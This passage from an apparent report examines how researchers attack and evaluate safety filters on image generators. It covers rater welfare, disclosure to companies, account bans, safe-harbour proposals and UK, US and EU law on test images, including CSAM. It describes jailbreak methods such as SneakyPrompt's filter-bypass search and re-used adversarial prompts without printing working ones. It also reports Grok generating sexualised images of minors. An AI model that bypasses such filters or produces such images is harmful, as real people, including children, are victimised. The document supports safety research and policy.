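Some disagreements, however, arise because raters click at random, misunderstand a question or can't make out the picture. Rastogi and colleagues included five harmless pairs as attention checks and reviewed the answers of raters who worked very fast, wrote almost no comments or chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. Someone who honestly finds most of these images harmless would give the same answers as someone who isn't paying attention, so the "not harmful" criterion could remove real opinions along with careless answers. A person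 looked at each case before excluding anyone, which reduces the risk. Asking raters to judge a few images twice would be another way to tell the two apart, because a rater with a settled opinion should usually repeat it.

The better approach depends on what a paper claims. If it claims that an attack defeated a nudity filter, it should use a clear definition and trained annotators, and the remaining disagreement is mostly error. If it claims that a model's images are offensive or demeaning, the reactions of the people concerned are part of what it is trying to measure. It should then report the spread of the ratings and who gave them, because an average of 2 could mean that everyone was mildly bothered or that half the raters were appalled.

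### Protecting the raters

In studies like these, people have to look at images that most would rather avoid. Quaye and colleagues considered it unethical to make challenge participants check each other's submissions, which is the usual practice on the website that hosted the challenge, so they gave the work to the professional raters, who had access to support for dealing with harmful material. This made the group of checkers less varied. Participants could choose which kinds of harm to explore, and received advice on what to do if an image upset them.

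For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues recruited only people who had told Prolific they were willing to take part in studies with harmful content. An internal review board approved the study, and the raters consented after reading about its risks. A tutorial showed them examples of the sexual and violent images they would see, so they could decide whether to continue. During the study, each image stayed hidden until the rater had read the prompt and clicked to reveal it. Raters could skip any prompt-image pair or leave at any time, and the instructions encouraged them to take breaks and pointed them to sources of psychological support.

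Everyone who completed the study received $22.50. They took 37 minutes on average, which works out to about $36 an hour, but times varied widely. A careful rater who took breaks and needed an hour earned only $22.50 for that hour. A fixed payment rewards people for hurrying through distressing material. Paying for the time spent, up to a generous limit, would remove that incentive.

These protections may also make the scores understate how harmful the general public would find the images, because people who avoid harmful content never joined the study and participants could skip the prompts that worried them most. Rastogi and colleagues also excluded raters with fewer than 45 ratings from the main analysis. If skipped pairs did not count as ratings, this rule would have excluded anyone who skipped more than about ten of the 55 pairs, and these may have been the most sensitive raters. Researchers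 can let raters skip images and still learn from the skips by publishing how often each image was skipped.

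## What attack papers publish, withhold and disclose

Researchers have to decide how much of an attack to publish. Readers can't check a success rate reported on its own, but publishing every prompt and image lets anyone use the attack. Most papers publish something in between, though they differ in what they withhold and in whether the researchers warned the companies before publishing.

### What defenders and misusers gain from each part

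| Part of the work | What a defender gains | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | A reason to test and repair the safeguard | Knowledge of which service is weak |
| The method, in words | Enough to understand the weakness and look for a general fix | A plan that still takes skill to carry out |
| Code | A way to test any filter and compare defences | The attack without the skill, for any new request |
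| Working prompts | Test cases and training examples for a filter | Harmful images at once, until the filter changes |
| Generated images | Material for checking detectors and judges | The harmful images themselves |
| Annotations | Error rates, and a way to recalculate the success rate | Little, unless the labels show which published prompts work best |

If a paper publishes working prompts, people can misuse the model without searching for their own. In the SneakyPrompt tests on DALL·E 2, the search often failed, but the prompts it found kept working. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker who re-uses other people's prompts avoids the cost of the queries and is less likely to be detected.

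A published list of prompts covers only the requests on it, and the prompts work only on filters with the weakness they exploit. None of the hand-written prompts that Rando and colleagues had published for Stable Diffusion's filter got past DALL·E 2. Attack code stays useful for longer, because people can use it to find new prompts after a company updates its filter.

Adversarial prompts are also useful to defenders. Yang and colleagues suggest training filters on them, although they warn that attackers may still find new ones. A company can receive the prompts privately, so public release mainly benefits outside researchers, who need the same prompts to compare defences or check a published result.

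### Cats, dogs and masked pictures

Yang and colleagues made SneakyPrompt's code public. The paper's main illustration uses the cats and dogs from the animal-filter test, and the explicit images are in an appendix. This helps readers avoid the explicit images but doesn't limit what the code can do.

The illustration may also have misled some readers about what the paper contained. DailyAI's *SneakyPrompts can jailbreak Stable Diffusion and DALL-E* (2023) reported that the paper showed no NSFW images, although its appendix did. The news site ZME Science repeated one of the paper's example prompts. Researchers can't control where a prompt spreads once they publish it, even if they meant it only for specialists.

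The PGJ paper, which describes one of the attacks that Jin and colleagues retested, has a content warning and masks its images. Masking protects readers and can protect real people whose likenesses appear in the images, but someone who can follow the method can generate the same kind of image without the mask.

Masking also makes labels hard to check. Detectors often disagree about whether a picture shows exposed anatomy or only bare skin, and a black bar usually covers that part of the picture, so readers have to trust the researchers' label. Publishing the definition behind the label and the votes of independent annotators would partly make up for this.

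Jin and colleagues released the datasets and attack artefacts from JailbreakDiffBench. Other researchers can use them to test new defences on the same material, and they may help explain oddities in the results, such as the identical bypass and success rates of three attacks. Many of the target prompts came from collections that were already public, including I2P, so releasing them again gave misusers little new. Adversarial versions that people have confirmed to work are more sensitive, because they save misusers the work of finding and checking them.

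### What happened when researchers told the companies

In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the affected company about a weakness and give it time to respond before they publish. Yang and colleagues told OpenAI about their attack through its online portal and by email but received no response. They told Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, in a video call, and the company wanted to work with them on stronger filters.

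ZME Science reported that OpenAI had updated its models to counter SneakyPrompt and that Stability AI was still working on its defences. On 18 November 2023, DailyAI mentioned no fix from either company. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI could have changed its filter without replying to the researchers. Rerunning the old prompts on a known date would have shown whether the attack still worked.

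Stability AI used privately shared prompts from another attack paper, *SurrogatePrompt* (2023), to reproduce the problem, and promised a fix. Midjourney took the results "under advisement". Private disclosure thus gave Stability AI the main benefit of working prompts, which is seeing the failure for itself, without the need for a public copy.

*When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025), a paper on attacks that unfold over several messages, reports that its researchers sent companies their findings and proposed defences through feedback channels and by email. Its ethics statement gives no dates and mentions no replies. The ethics section of *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024) doesn't mention notifying the providers of the four services tested. It justifies the work as revealing a severe safety problem and raising awareness of it. That is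 a reason for doing the research, but it doesn't explain why the public should learn of the weakness before, or at the same time as, the companies that could fix it.

A company can respond more easily when the fix is a new feature in its own product. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2023) shows how someone can work out a prompt from the picture it produced and so avoid paying for the prompt. The researchers reported their findings to two marketplaces where people sell prompts. PromptBase, one of the two, acknowledged the findings and launched a watermark editor that sellers could use to protect their pictures.

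A claim of coordinated disclosure needs dates. Yang and colleagues don't say when they contacted OpenAI and Stability AI, so readers can't tell whether the companies knew about the attack before the May 2023 preprint, which linked to the code. A useful disclosure statement would give the date of first contact, what the researchers sent, any reply, and the result of a later retest. These few lines would help other researchers judge which reporting channels work.

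### Two studies of ethics in security papers

These cases can't show how common disclosure is. Two larger studies have counted how often related papers discuss ethics or disclosure, although neither sampled attacks on image generators specifically.

Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). Of the other 315 papers, 270 had a dedicated ethics section and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere.

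The 73% isn't a rate of misconduct. Most of the 839 papers offered theory, proofs, system designs or ways of detecting vulnerabilities, and did not report specific vulnerabilities or study people. A mathematical proof may raise few ethical questions. Of the 116 papers with human participants, where those questions are more obvious, 102 discussed ethics.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also found that 257 papers, or 22% of the total, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. The share of researchers who disclosed a vulnerability after finding one must be higher, because many papers had found nothing to disclose. Only 159 papers discussed balancing or reducing risks in light of the benefits. Papers may mention disclosure more often partly because telling a company is easier to describe in a sentence than the reasons for publishing code.

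The other study covers language processing, where researchers attack models that read and write text. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024:

| What Lent and colleagues looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 41 papers (51%) |
| Misuse named as a possible harm | 37% |
| A statement that coordinated disclosure took place | None |
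| No usable public code | 36% |

The last row includes papers with broken links or empty repositories as well as papers that offered no code. So more than a third of the researchers neither reported warning anyone nor released usable code.

Lent and colleagues searched the papers for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company", and found no paper that reported coordinated disclosure. Some researchers may have told a company without saying so. Many attacked older open models such as Google's BERT, or small models they had trained themselves, where it is less obvious whom to tell or what that person could do. By contrast, each hosted image service has an owner that can change its filters.

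The 51% and 73% figures are not a fair comparison of the two fields, because the samples contain different kinds of paper. Lent and colleagues chose only papers about attacks and defences, while the other study included everything the four conferences published. An equivalent count for image attacks would start with papers that report a working attack on a named service, then record whether and when the researchers told the company and what they released.

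### What conferences require

According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the security conferences IEEE Security and Privacy, NDSS, USENIX Security and ACM CCS could all reject unethical research in 2024, but none required papers to discuss ethics. ACM CCS gave minimal guidance on disclosing vulnerabilities, while the other three set out expectations. USENIX Security changed its rules for 2025 and now has its own ethics guidelines, requires every submission to discuss ethics and allows extra space for the discussion.

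A compulsory statement makes it harder for researchers to ignore the question but doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found a few papers that claimed to follow ethical guidelines without saying which ones. Researchers could meet a loosely worded rule by writing that their work will "raise awareness", without saying whether they published working prompts. Conferences could ask about each item in the first table separately, and about the date of any disclosure.

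University approval doesn't fill this gap. Yang and colleagues' review board exempted SneakyPrompt from review, but an exemption is almost no evidence that code or prompts are safe to publish. Such boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study, and they may have no expertise in software vulnerabilities and no authority over research without human participants. In one well-known case, researchers submitted faulty changes to the Linux operating system to see whether its volunteer developers would notice. Their review board decided that this wasn't research on human subjects. The researchers withdrew their paper after it was accepted, amid criticism that they had experimented on the developers without consent.

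### Whether openness helps defenders more than misusers

Lent and colleagues argue that researchers should publish code where appropriate. Criminals will find time to rebuild an attack from its description, but defenders have many other duties and may not. Security specialists also generally reject secrecy as a defence, because secrets are hard to keep and can create false confidence.

Openness also lets other people find mistakes. Jin and colleagues could relabel the I2P prompts only because Schramowski and colleagues had published them. Researchers also need working versions of attacks and defences to retest them. If all of this material had been withheld, many doubtful success rates would have gone unchallenged.

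The comparison with ordinary software has limits, however. When researchers reveal a fault in a web browser, its users can install an update or switch to another browser. A person who appears in a faked sexual image can do neither, and may never have used the image generator. Only the company can repair a hosted service, so the people a published attack may harm can do very little in response.

Lent and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Rapid7 that found attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. They use this to show how slowly defenders can react. It is at least as good an argument for warning the company whose model is attacked before publishing anything, since a defender who learns of an attack at the same time as everyone else has no time to prepare before others can use it.

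Advance warning works best when the company can make a quick repair, such as blocking a prompt or retraining a small filter, without changing the image generator. If the problem lies in what the generator has learned, the company may have to retrain it at great expense, and 90 days may not be enough. As Lent and colleagues note, a developer can't repair a model by changing a few lines of code. The company can still use the warning to decide whether to accept the risk or restrict the service.

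Developers of open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion can't recall downloaded copies or force anyone to install a better filter, so disclosing an attack to them is less effective. Publishing the attack can also be less dangerous, because users who can delete the filter don't need an adversarial prompt, and those facing a version with concept erasure can often download the original instead. The greater risk is that the same method may work on hosted services, as SneakyPrompt did on DALL·E 2.

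Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers make a reasonable effort to warn the providers of open models anyway, by writing to them or opening an issue on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Issues on these sites are usually public, so a report there should not include working prompts. If there is no suitable owner, researchers can contact a computer emergency response team, which handles reports of security problems. Each report requires personal correspondence, which becomes a burden when a paper covers many systems. A study of seven hosted generators could mean contacting several companies, each with its own procedure.

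Researchers may also decide that they have nothing new to report to developers. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of attacks on text models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, withholds the successful prompts because the exact wording could help misusers. The author did not notify the three companies before publication, reasoning that the general strategies were already well known. These two reasons are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording would help a misuser more than the published strategies do, it would probably help the companies too, and the author could easily have sent it to them.

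### Delays, access on request and other compromises

Delaying publication gives a company time to act without keeping the work secret permanently. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. Conference review often takes at least that long, so the delay need not slow a paper down unless the researchers want to post a preprint. Programmes that pay people to report weaknesses in AI models can delay publication too. One that Mozilla founded, 0DIN (2025), lists a DALL·E 3 report as disclosed on 13 March 2025 and published on 20 August, 160 days later.

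Delaying publication until a company has repaired its service makes the result harder to replicate, because nobody else can repeat the attack on the version the researchers tested. The company can confirm the result, as Stability AI did when it reproduced the SurrogatePrompt problem, but it has an interest in playing down how serious the weakness was. A second research team could provide independent evidence by running a sample of the prompts before the repair, under the same promise of confidentiality.

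Some researchers share sensitive material only on request. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* keeps its unsafe examples in a password-protected repository. *ADVERSA* offers full artefacts for replication and reserves summaries of two withheld attack objectives for "verified AI safety researchers". Restricting access stops casual copying but can't prevent a recipient from passing the files on.

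Limiting access to verified researchers lets the authors decide who may check their work. They can refuse a critic or stop answering emails after they change jobs, and a new researcher without contacts may struggle to get verified. Written criteria would help, as would leaving the decision to a university archive or another third party with no stake in the result.

Publishing only aggregate figures, such as the number of harmful images for each prompt, is safer still. Readers can use these counts to recalculate the success rate and find some errors. But they need the prompts and images to check whether the target prompts asked for prohibited content and whether the judge mistook bare shoulders for nudity. Both problems are among the largest sources of error in this research.

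Researchers can also demonstrate a method on a harmless substitute, as Yang and colleagues did with their animal filter. SneakyPrompt got past an image classifier for cats and dogs for 99% of requests, and past a comparable NSFW classifier for 100%. The re-use rates were further apart, at 59% and 72%. The animals were therefore a reasonable substitute for testing whether the search worked, and others could repeat the test without producing anything harmful. They don't help test how well people or detectors recognise harm, because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a cat.

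How much a paper should withhold depends on what it claims. A paper that introduces a method can often demonstrate it on a substitute and report the sensitive results in aggregate. If a paper mainly claims that a particular service is unsafe, someone outside the team should see the actual prompts and images, even if the public doesn't. Lent and colleagues say that researchers who decide their code is too dangerous to release should ask whether it is still right to publish the rest.

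### Account bans and the safe-harbour proposal

Researchers who want to disclose a weakness may have broken a company's rules to find it. Terms of service commonly prohibit users from bypassing safeguards or generating prohibited images, with no clear exception for research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warned that this discourages outside testing, because companies can close a researcher's account or even sue. (Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker would.)

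Longpre and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. In one case, an artist investigating whether Midjourney copied existing works lost access repeatedly and without warning. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Longpre's team withheld details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge how common or justified the suspensions were.

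The threat can also influence what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues suggest that some may study text rather than "more evocative visual outputs" because they fear the consequences. Downloadable models are attractive partly because nobody can close an account for testing them. This may help explain why so many attack papers rely on Stable Diffusion, although it is also free and makes experiments easier to repeat. If so, there is the least published evidence about the services that are strictest with researchers.

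Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for companies. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. In the United States, the promise would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which concerns unauthorised access to computers, and under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on bypassing technical protections. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, because it might then withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

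Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would review applications for access independently, restore accounts it had closed by mistake and explain how to appeal against a suspension. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers on the company's behalf and give them traceable access keys. The approving organisation would then be responsible for any misuse.

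In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the policy, respect other people's privacy and report weaknesses promptly. They would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so someone who published working prompts on the day they found them would lose the proposal's protection.

One objection is that misusers would pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, so a company could still sue anyone else. Account suspensions are harder to handle, because a company has to act while the prompts are arriving, and a large test of an attack may look just like misuse. Advance approval would solve much of this problem, but it would take time, and it could exclude companies' critics if companies worked with only a few chosen partners.

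When Longpre and colleagues published the proposal in March 2024, most protection covered only conventional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. OpenAI had extended its policy after seeing an early draft to cover research on "model vulnerability" and academic work on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Midjourney had an appeals process but met none of the other seven criteria in the paper's comparison of access and enforcement policies, and it offered no safe harbour.

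The proposed safe harbour covers civil claims, but a company can't waive criminal law. This matters especially for image generators, because in some places it is a crime to knowingly generate certain pictures, even to test a safeguard.

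## Legal limits on generating and keeping test images

Researchers normally measure an attack by generating the image and checking what it shows. They generally can't do this lawfully for sexual images of children in the United States or the United Kingdom, because making or keeping such an image can be a crime even if nobody else sees it and the company running the service has agreed to the test.

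Testing can breach legal limits on generating images even when a safeguard works. If an image filter withholds a picture, the researchers record a failed attack, but the service has still generated the image.

Large tests can also produce illegal images by accident. Suppose one in 1,000 images from prompts for adult nudity shows a figure who looks underage. A test with 200 prompts and 20 seeds each would then have a 98% chance of producing at least one such image. Researchers need legal advice before they start, because keeping such an image as evidence could count as possession.

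### No federal protection for testers in the United States

AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is generally illegal in the United States. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reported that companies and researchers had no federal protection when testing whether a model can produce it. The First Amendment protects images not based on any real child unless they are obscene. But according to an article on the legal website Lawfare, sexually explicit images of children would count as obscene with only narrow exceptions. The First Amendment therefore offers testers little protection, because they can't know in advance whether an image will be obscene or resemble a real child.

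Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws against possessing CSAM. Mithani notes that these exemptions don't protect researchers from the stricter federal laws, so a researcher could comply with Arkansas law and still face federal charges. The same problem would limit the "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor" that OpenAI asks states to adopt in its *Child Protection Blueprint*. OpenAI has an interest in such a rule because it would reduce the company's own legal risk.

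The issue became more prominent after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* quotes a post from Grok's account about a sexualised picture of two girls, apparently aged 12 to 16, that the chatbot had generated in December 2025. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which classifies such material in the United Kingdom, said it had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web, allegedly generated by Grok.

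Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, responded with an article in the *New York Times*. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that companies should test their models rigorously for ways to make illegal sexual content, but that current law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. According to a summary on the news site Newser, she wanted Congress to hold hearings and create a safe harbour for responsible testing. In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, she said the protection should cover both researchers and developers who act in good faith.

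Pfefferkorn had already discussed several ways to protect such testing from prosecution with Mithani, and preferred a narrow federal law. The Department of Justice could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute it, similar to its 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A letter would be quicker than a law, but a later administration could withdraw a letter or an executive order. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, although negotiating them one at a time would not work for the whole industry.

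### Objections to a testing exemption

One fear about granting immunity, as with the voluntary safe harbour for AI research, is that people engaged in misuse would pose as safety workers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would make false claims easier to detect, but it would exclude independent researchers unless an outside body could approve them.

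Pfefferkorn has also encountered the objection in Congress that an exemption would help large technology companies when they should be punished. But Congress could protect the people who run controlled tests without reducing a company's liability for what it releases, and could still hold the company responsible if it ignored the results.

Pixel Envy supports a change in the law but doubts that xAI is much interested in a safer model, at least for content less extreme than CSAM. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a safe harbour. It would remove an excuse for not testing, but a company that didn't want to know the results could still decline to test unless lawmakers required it.

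Exempt testers would also produce new illegal images, which could leak or distress the people who check them. An exemption would therefore need rules on who may see the images, how long testers may keep them and how testers must destroy them. These risks justify a narrow, closely supervised exemption. They are weaker reasons to have no exemption, because criminals already run the same experiments without these precautions.

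### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

British law has covered realistic computer-made images since 1994, when Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A 2009 law covers some less realistic images. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* quotes the criminal lawyer Daniel Jackson, who sees a grey area between the two laws for pictures that are highly realistic but still recognisably artificial. The uncertainty is about which offence applies, so it offers a tester little protection. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* confirms that creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse images is already illegal.

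Under section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, may make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. Testers may investigate whether someone built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material. They may also test whether a technology can create such material, which would cover tests of ordinary commercial image generators.

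The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester has this defence only after the minister has made regulations and authorised that tester. A researcher who tests first and applies later would have no protection under section 111 for the earlier work, even if their intentions were good.

The government announced the plan in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, which names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The Act doesn't limit authorisation to them, so a minister could also authorise a university. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and make it a criminal offence to break the conditions. When Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, introduced the testing defence, he said that testers could otherwise face prosecution and that the conditions would be rigorous (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Small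 academic teams may find the conditions hard to meet.

The original proposal concerned only tools for making child abuse images. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, set out a wider version that also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Section 112 lists the offences to which the regulations may provide a defence. Here are the offences most relevant to image tests in England and Wales:

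| Offence | Start | On the section 112 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Making or possessing realistic sexual images of children | Before the 2026 Act | Yes |
| Making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create child abuse images | Not in force in late August 2026 | Yes |
| Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent | 6 February 2026 | Yes |
| Making or supplying a tool for creating intimate images of people | 29 June 2026 | No |
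| Possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation | 6 November 2026 | Yes |
| Possessing or publishing pornographic images of sex between relatives | 6 November 2026 | No |
| Possessing or publishing pornographic images of someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16 | 6 November 2026 | No |

The testing defence could therefore cover only some of the images in a single test batch. The minister can change the list by further regulations, but until then even an authorised tester would need another defence for the offences marked "No".

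Some of those defences already exist. A person accused of making an intimate-image tool can try to prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The offence for child abuse tools has the same defence, and others specifically for the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom. A safety researcher could argue that finding a weakness prevents crime, but would have to prove it in court. The government's decision to create a separate authorisation system suggests that it didn't want testers to depend on this argument.

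### Prompts, code and instructions

Researchers may also have to be careful with text and software. The Act defines a child abuse image generator as a "thing" made or adapted for use in creating such images, which can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form". According to the factsheet, the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. General-purpose attack code would probably fall outside the offence. A collection of adversarial prompts written specifically to produce child abuse images is harder to classify, because it is electronic information made for that use. The offence carries a maximum sentence of five years.

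The Act also extends an existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover advice about creating AI-generated child abuse images. This change was not yet in force in late August 2026 either. Once it is, possessing a detailed description of an attack for creating such images could be illegal even if it contained no pictures, so withholding the images would not make it safe to publish the text.

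The offence for intimate-image tools covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply them, and has a maximum sentence of three years. It applies to a tool if a reasonable person would think it was for creating intimate images of people. The accused has a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without the consent of the people shown. This would be difficult for a researcher who had posted the code on a public website, and easier for one who had shared it only with recipients they had checked.

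### Intimate and pornographic images of adults

Creating an intimate image of an adult without their consent has been an offence in England and Wales since 6 February 2026. The law concerns images that appear to show an actual person, so a researcher who uses a celebrity's name to test a nudity filter takes a much greater legal risk than one who describes an invented adult. Adults can also consent to the use of their likenesses, which allows researchers to test for these images directly, something they can never do for images of children.

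Requesting such an image is a separate offence. If a prompt to an image service counts as a request, a researcher could be at risk even when the service refuses.

The pornography offences apply to a wider range of test images. Ministry of Justice guidance, *Crime and Policing Act 2026: Offences relating to pornography* (2026), covers these offences in England and Wales, where they took effect on 6 November 2026. They depend partly on whether a reasonable person would think the people shown were real. The law firm PCB Byrne's article *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that they can therefore apply to realistic AI images.

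Researchers should also check their old data, because the offences cover material that someone still possesses, whenever they made or obtained it. A team that generated thousands of sexual and violent images in 2024 may have some that became illegal to keep in November 2026. The maximum sentence for possession is two years, or three for images involving someone who is or pretends to be under 16, and the maximum for publication is five years.

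For the offences concerning relatives and people under 16, a court also considers information associated with the image, which would seem to include a prompt stored beside it. An image of two adults might therefore be illegal because its prompt describes them as closely related or describes one as a child. Researchers who review only the images could miss this.

The accused has a defence if they can prove a "legitimate reason" for possessing the image. The sections that create this defence don't define the phrase or mention research, so a researcher can't be sure a court would accept safety testing as a legitimate reason. A written plan, university approval and prompt deletion would help to show that the images served a real purpose. Prosecutors need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which makes prosecution of a careful researcher less likely but doesn't make the images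 legal.

The defence for publishing is more specific because the accused must prove a legitimate reason for giving the image to the people who received it. Giving an image to even one other person counts as publishing, so each transfer needs its own justification. For example, a researcher might have a good reason to send an image to a trained annotator but not to post it in a public dataset.

### The European Union's ban

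The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. Researchers need to find out whether it covers people who test image generators as well as the companies that supply them. They also need to check national criminal law, because a research exception in EU rules on AI would not necessarily protect them from prosecution in a member state for possessing the images.

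### Testing the components separately

Researchers can gather some evidence about whether a model could produce illegal images without generating any. One approach relies on compositionality, a model's ability to combine things it has learned separately. Mithani reports the view of Thorn, a non-profit that develops child-protection technology, that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can also produce sexual images of children. Testers can check for the two abilities separately, using ordinary pictures of children and pictures of adults.

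If a model can depict both components separately, its developer has good reason to add safeguards or remove one of the abilities. But testing the components separately doesn't show whether existing safeguards would stop the combination. Evaluators also can't estimate the combination's success rate by multiplying the rates for the components. A model that depicts one component in 90% of attempts and the other in 80% may not produce the combination 72% of the time, because a filter may specifically block it.

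A model that seems to lack one ability may still be unsafe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model whose developers had automatically removed about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still generate an image of a child wearing glasses. If the original data had included a million pictures of children, about 60,000 would have remained, which may be plenty to learn from.

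The glasses example also shows how researchers can study combinations using a harmless substitute. If a safeguard can't prevent a harmless combination it is meant to prevent, it probably won't reliably prevent a harmful one. Success with the substitute is weaker evidence than failure, since the model may handle the prohibited combination differently.

### Testing refusals without making images

A developer can test a prompt filter without generating any images by disconnecting the image generator and sending prompts only to the filter. The result shows how many prohibited requests the filter would block. The test can cover many prompts with little compute, and the developer can repeat it after every update.

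Outside researchers usually can't test a hosted service's prompt filter separately from its image generator. If they send a prohibited prompt and the filter fails, the service will generate an illegal image. To avoid this, they need the company to give them access to the filter alone, and even then they must consider any laws that apply to the prompts.

A refusal test measures how often prompts get past the prompt filter. This bypass rate can be far higher than the attack success rate, as it was for PGJ in the *JailbreakDiffBench* retest. The test can't show how many of the prompts that pass would produce a harmful image, or whether concept erasure or an image filter would stop what the prompt filter missed.

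If a filter blocks all 300 prompts in a random sample, the true bypass rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, about 10,000 of a million such prompts would get through. Attackers also choose their wording to defeat the filter, so their prompts may succeed far more often than those in the sample.

The two methods are more useful together. If a model has both component abilities and its filter misses many prohibited requests, the developer should treat the risk as serious without waiting for an image as proof. If the filter blocks nearly all the requests, the risk is lower, but the developer still doesn't know how the model would respond to any that get through.

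### Leaving the test to an authorised body

An authorised organisation can examine the images themselves, so it can measure directly what others have to infer by indirect methods. It can also test image detectors on real illegal material, for which adult pictures are no substitute. NudeNet's accuracy on adults, for instance, is not evidence that a detector can judge a person's age.

In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was the only group with federal authorisation to handle CSAM when Mithani wrote in 2025. Thorn's engineers had to wait for feedback from authorised partners when their detection models performed badly. David Rust-Smith, a Thorn engineer, said that this slowed the work and that Thorn would do more testing itself if the legal risks were clearer.

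Delays matter because companies keep changing their image services. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* describes testing before release and again after major changes to a model or product. A slow outside test may not keep up with those changes.

Other researchers also can't check the results by looking at the images. They would have to rely on the definitions and counts that the authorised body published, unless a second authorised body repeated a sample of the test.

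### Why an untested category is not a safe one

Child sexual abuse is not one of the concepts in I2P, so a paper that uses only those prompts can't show how well a safeguard blocks images of it, even if the attack success rate for sexual content is close to zero. The researchers may have left the category out because of the law, a decision by their university or the limits of an existing dataset, none of which is evidence about the model.

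Few companies discuss this kind of testing publicly, possibly because they fear legal consequences, according to Mithani. A company's silence is therefore hard to interpret. Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site CivitAI committed in 2024 to safety principles from Thorn that include such testing, and a spokesperson for Anthropic said that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material. These statements include no success rates.

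The factsheet describes offenders who train ready-made models further on abuse images or pictures of a particular child. The IWF found a web page with links to such models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. Even a good test of the refusal rate of a company's hosted service would miss this important form of misuse, because these offenders do not need to get past the service's filters.

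Tests of still images are also weak evidence about video. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet reports this as a 26,385% increase, which implies that the IWF found only 13 the year before. Those counts depend partly on where the IWF looked, but they are a good reason not to assume that a test of still images covers everything a model can produce.

In a results table, researchers should mark an omitted category "not tested" and give the reason. A zero would mean they tested it and found no harmful images, and a blank leaves unclear whether they tested it. If they used an indirect method, they should label the result with what it measures, such as the prompt filter's refusal rate, and exclude it from the average attack success rate.
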